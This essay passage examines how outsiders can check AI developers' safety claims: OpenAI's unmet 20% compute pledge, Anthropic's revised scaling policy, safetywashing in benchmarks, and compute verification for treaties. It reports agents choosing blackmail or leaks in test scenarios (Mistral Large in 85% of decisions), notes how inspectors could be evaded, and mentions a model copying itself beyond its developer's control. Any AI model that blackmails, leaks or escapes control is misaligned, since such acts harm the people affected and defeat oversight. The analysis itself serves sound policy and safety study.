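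In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts because the users were in places where it does not offer its service, so it never had to decide what the research was for. If a scientist in Boston had asked for the same help with the same explanation, the company would have had to judge the purpose.

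## Whether the stated purposes of AI projects can be checked

Outsiders have to judge what AI companies are doing, just as the companies have to judge what their users are doing. Several developers of the most capable models say they build them partly to make AI safe. If that purpose justifies the danger, the companies ought to act in the ways it requires. Governments have a similar problem with one another, because a state that says it is training AI for science or commerce could use the same computers for something else.

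### The safety argument for building powerful models

The strongest form of the argument has two parts, and the first is about research. Some faults appear only in very capable models, so the people trying to fix them need such models. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it had no way to control an AI system much smarter than humans. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work. Its main tool for making AI safe was therefore automated AI research, which could also speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

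The second part is that if someone will build these systems anyway, the world is better off with careful developers in the lead, because they can show rivals which safeguards are practical and warn governments about what is coming. Anthropic has some evidence for this. In 2023 it was the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

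The research part of the argument does not clearly pass the necessity test. Safety researchers need access to powerful models, but that doesn't require several companies to race to sell them. OpenAI itself wrote that researchers could use the models available at the time to study many of the problems. The competition part is a claim about marginal risk, which every company in a race can make about its own model. Neither objection shows that the people making the argument are insincere.

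Outsiders can't easily test whether an AI company is sincere when it says it wants to lead for the sake of safety. Such a company will train the largest models it can and sell products to pay for them, but so will a company that only wants to lead. Racing is therefore weak evidence of either motive. Outsiders learn more from conduct that helps safety but puts the company at a disadvantage in the race, such as giving scarce chips to safety researchers, stopping when it reaches a risk limit, letting outsiders test its models and report what they find, or supporting laws that would bind it.

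Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted the company's charter to include a "merge and assist" clause. Under the clause, if a rival came closer to safely building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and give that rival its resources. As Microsoft's investment in OpenAI closed in 2019, Amodei found that Microsoft had received a veto over any such merger. This account relies on the notes of Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, a competitor. If it is right, OpenAI gave an investor the power to block a promise that a company interested only in winning would not want to keep.

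### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years for work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. A new Superalignment team would lead the work. Ten months later its two leaders resigned and the company disbanded the team.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised share. They said OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

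The pledge was too vague to check properly. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. At 5% a year, the team would have been due about 4% by the time it closed. This can only be roughly compared with the 1–2% figure, because it is unclear what total that figure is a share of. If OpenAI's computing power grew, 20% of what it had secured by July 2023 would be a shrinking share of its total. But if most of the promised computing power was due in the fourth year, OpenAI closed the team before it had to provide most of it.

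In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the commitment as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If the 20% includes that existing work, OpenAI could keep its promise without doing much more of the research it had announced. Owners who broaden a stated purpose after falling short of it deserve as much suspicion over chips as they would over uranium.

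The refused requests are better evidence than the low total, because a sincere company might have had few useful experiments to run. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike supported it under his own name. OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it had to keep improving its safety work.

The promise may still have been sincere in 2023. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November of that year, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, joined a failed attempt to remove Altman. Another source said it had been bad from the start. OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, so people who sincerely made a four-year promise could be overruled at the next review. A change of influence inside a company can therefore affect how its computing is used as much as a change of government can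 affect how a stock of uranium is used.

Outsiders know about the shortfall because staff talked, at some risk to themselves. OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the shares of former employees who criticised it, although Altman said it had never done so and was changing the terms. An auditor with access to records of chip use could have established the team's share without staff having to take that risk. The auditor would still have needed a definition of safety research, because training a chatbot to be more helpful and less harmful is both safety work and product development.

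### Pausing when a limit is reached

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause. Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive explained that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

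Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had done little. And one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, since RAND, an American research institute, had judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible". Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes safety goals, grades itself on them, and reports on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

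Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote already let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a commitment Anthropic would not have kept.

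That is a fair defence of the company's honesty, but outsiders lost the part of the policy that was easiest to check. It is easier to tell whether a company has stopped training than to judge its progress towards a goal it set itself, since it can always find some. The new policy also moved the threshold for automated AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic only recommends that the industry as a whole make such a case. The old threshold may have been badly placed, but a company that never meant to stop would also move the threshold further off as models got closer to it.

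Anthropic issued three further revisions by 26 May. Revising rules often is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but outsiders get little reassurance when a company passes a test it can rewrite.

If competition is what prevents Anthropic from pausing, the company should want rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought in March that it was doing less to bring such rules about than its own reasoning required. In February, Anthropic had set itself a goal of publishing concrete proposals for rules that become stricter as the risk grows. Pressing governments to adopt them would be better evidence of sincerity than anything Anthropic does to stay ahead, because the rules would slow Anthropic down too. This evidence would not be conclusive, since the rules could burden smaller rivals more.

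Outside testing is the least developed of these checks. Anthropic's February policy requires independent review of a risk report only if the model could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams and Anthropic has removed a significant amount from the public version. Anthropic said its models at the time did not require this review, though it was running trial reviews. A third party does check each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, and many staff can read the unredacted reports. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports, and few governments would accept that much discretion in a uranium inventory.

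### Safety scores and capability

Developers can also defend their work by its results, such as higher scores on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether such scores measure anything besides general ability. Several of the researchers are from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71% of that variation. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse order. Different capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one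 another, so a safety test whose correlation with capability is at least that high is hard to distinguish from another capability test.

| Test (higher scores mean safer) | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
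| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating whatever answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined largely track capability. A developer can raise its scores on those tests just by training a bigger model, and then present the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing. For example, they found that Google DeepMind had reported results from part of a bias test as a safety measure, although that part tested reading comprehension and the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

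The figure of one half depends on which tests count as safety tests, and some of the choices are odd. Ren and colleagues included QuALITY, which is a reading test. They also included a set of hard science questions because its creators had suggested using it to study human supervision of AI. The models they tested ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of 2024. Such large differences in ability can hide differences in safety that would show up among equally strong models.

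An improvement can still be real when the correlation is high. A model that understands moral norms better may well cause fewer accidents. But if scaling alone brings the improvement, the developer can't credit it to separate safety work. The bottom rows of the table also show that stronger models flattered users more and knew more about weapons, which counts against the claim that better models are safer.

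Later tests on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, found that the link between capability and safety varied by test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. More capable models tended to complete more customer-service tasks, with a correlation of 0.60 (on a scale from −1 to 1). They tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), and capability was almost unrelated to resisting jailbreaks (0.08). When the researchers expanded the set to about 40 models, the correlation was −0.16 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks. These changes could be due to chance, but neither set of results suggests that more capable models reliably behave more safely.

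Wang and colleagues also found that models of similar capability differed in safety depending on who made them. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Some part of how a company trains its models probably matters, although the study can't show which part. Outsiders could therefore learn more by comparing developers at the same level of capability than by watching one developer's scores rise.

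Anyone checking a project's stated purpose would need to choose the tests carefully. In R-Judge, one of the tests Wang and colleagues studied, models must pick out dangerous behaviour in records of what AI agents did. A program that called every record unsafe would score higher than five of the 21 models, even though those five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. In AgentHarm, another of the tests, models are told to carry out harmful tasks, and a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models compared, scored as the safest on AgentHarm, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. A developer that chose its own test could therefore describe that model as very safe or as nearly useless.

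Newer models aren't always safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product lines on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five lines and rose in four, including increases of 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 such tests, reports that in several of them more capable models were easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. Companies have since replaced most of the models in these studies, so the results don't establish how safe current models are, but they are a reason to check each new one.

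### What inspectors could learn about computing power

Governments that wanted to limit AI development would also have to check one another's claims. They would probably start with the chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors have to confirm that large computing clusters are used as declared and that those uses comply with the rules. Inspectors also have to make sure that nobody is using known clusters for undeclared work or hiding other clusters.

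Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they run | Inspectors must trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices check the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up | Operators may disguise one job as another |
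| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare what staff tell them | People can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies spy on one another | Third parties can't easily check the results |

States could start using the last three fairly soon. The technical methods need much more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until that research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reaches a similar judgment but argues that giving inspectors access can often replace technology. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

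Scher and Thiergart would find hidden chips by tracking them from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced chips, so the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Searching for data centres is less reliable because many modest ones may be able to train one model together.

Inspectors could then do "compute accounting", which resembles the accounting for uranium. For each data centre they would calculate

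unexplained computing = chips × hours − computing that inspectors have verified

Inspectors could verify a training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust and checking that the results match. The chip-hours they can't account for must also be too few for a violation. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a data centre has 100,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the limit would take about 69 million chip-hours, and the data centre has 876 million a year. Inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of its annual computing to rule out one violation. If ten such centres could work together, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of their combined computing.

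Chip use is harder to account for than nuclear material in one respect. An inspector who misses a canister of uranium can weigh it the next year, but can't go back and measure a chip-hour that has already been used. The operator therefore has to save enough data and code for inspectors to repeat the work later, and both are commercial secrets.

Even perfect accounting would verify only compliance with a technical rule. Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to show that the rule reduces the danger. For example, a government can comply with a limit on the size of training runs while training a smaller model on the most dangerous data it can find.

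### A biology model and 100,000 chips

The consistency test works well when a declared use needs a fixed amount of computing. Suppose a government says that the same 100,000 chips are for training a biology model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of data. Ren and colleagues use a standard rule to estimate the work needed:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

That gives 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ operations. The whole cluster does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so it would finish training in 3,000 seconds, or 50 minutes. In a year it could train the model about 10,500 times. A laboratory willing to wait a month would need only about 116 chips.

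Researchers rarely train a model only once, so an inspector should allow for failed runs and experiments.

| Job | Operations | Time on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The declared biology model | 1.2 × 10²³ | 50 minutes |
| The same model trained 1,000 times | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 5 weeks |
| A general model with 500 billion parameters, on 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁶ | 12 weeks |

Even a thousand full-sized experiments would leave the cluster idle for most of the year. A buyer of 100,000 advanced chips intends to use them, so the declaration must leave something out. The missing use could be a general model for an army, a commercial model, or renting the chips to other laboratories. As with Iraq's growth medium, the arithmetic can show that a stated purpose is false or incomplete without identifying the real one.

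A good fit between the stated purpose and the amount of computing would be no more reassuring than a good fit is for uranium. The owner of 116 chips passes this test, but a biology model of that size could be the more dangerous project if its training data covered human viruses. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe would not cover it either, because they are for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. To check a biology project, inspectors would have to look at the training data instead of the amount of computing.

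### Why "serving users" explains any cluster

A government could avoid the mismatch by declaring that the 100,000 chips are for running a model rather than training one. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs 10¹² operations per token. The cluster could produce 40 million tokens a second, or about 3.5 trillion a day. A billion users would use all of these tokens at about 3,500 each a day, or roughly 2,600 words. Far fewer users would be enough to use them all if the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or works as an agent for hours.

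A reactor the size of Bushehr burns about 20 tonnes of fuel a year regardless of what its owner says, but no physical fact determines how many tokens people want. An owner with spare AI chips can use a larger model, let it reason for longer or forecast more customers, and any of these might be an honest plan.

Inspectors could ask for evidence of customers, such as payments and network traffic leaving the building. This would expose a cluster that serves nobody, but it would work less well where the developer is its own customer. The chips do the same calculations whether a model is designing the next AI model or teaching algebra. To tell these uses apart, an inspector would have to read what the model writes, including private conversations and trade secrets.

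Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to make at least one difference visible, that between serving users and training a large model. Operators would divide the chips into groups of, for instance, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still send text to users, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together, because that requires exchanging huge amounts of data. In the example above, a group would produce about 51,000 tokens a second, or some 200 kilobytes of text. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 58 days. Even if inspectors allowed a hundred times as much traffic, it would take 14 hours, and a training run normally needs many thousands of such exchanges.

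Developers are finding ways to train with less communication between groups of chips, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit over time. The limit also only separates running models from training large ones. A single group of 128 chips could train the 10-billion-parameter biology model in 27 days without exchanging anything with other groups. The limit would not stop the automated researchers either, which only need to produce text.

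### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to limit military AI to fail because military AI will be widely used and hard to distinguish from civilian AI. Any sign of a system's real use would be buried in its code, which governments would be reluctant to show to inspectors. Both difficulties would remain even if rival governments trusted each other more and knew exactly what the technology could do.

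The theory is convincing about declared purposes, because in the "serving users" example an outsider could not tell an army's model from a company's without seeing what the model does. But there are several reasons to doubt that agreements must fail.

Governments may need to limit only the largest training runs rather than AI in general, much as nuclear inspectors monitor enrichment plants rather than all of physics. These runs use advanced chips from a narrow supply chain, and developers are likely to run them in a few large data centres if they have no agreement to evade. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, such training might count as a technology with few uses even if AI as a whole does not, and states have sometimes reached agreements on technologies in that category. This advantage will shrink if ordinary companies need similar clusters, or if better methods let smaller clusters do the same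 work.

Inspectors may also be able to check an AI system without learning its secrets. A sealed device that both sides have examined could in principle compare a chip's memory with a declared job and report only whether they match. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and attach it to existing chips. If such devices worked, integration would matter much less, because an inspection would no longer expose the owner's other work. But they have to withstand a determined government with physical possession of the chips, and nobody has shown that they can.

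The best reason for doubt is that some agreements wouldn't need to separate military from civilian uses. A model that its developers cannot control is dangerous whether an army or a university trained it. Governments that feared this could limit every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, and inspectors would only have to measure size. The NPT similarly bans nuclear explosives even for digging canals. Everyone would give up the civilian benefits of the largest models, so governments would have to believe the danger outweighed them. Such a limit would also miss small specialised models, and governments would have to lower the threshold as developers learned to do more with less computing.

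Where limits on capabilities won't work, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules about behaviour. Governments could agree not to attack hospitals or power grids with AI, and watch for attacks instead of inspecting models. Victims already investigate cyberattacks, so watching for them requires no access to anyone's data centre. But governments could respond only after the damage has begun. A government can restore a hacked power grid, but it can't recall a pathogen that has started to spread, and it might not be able to recall a model that has copied itself beyond its developer's control.
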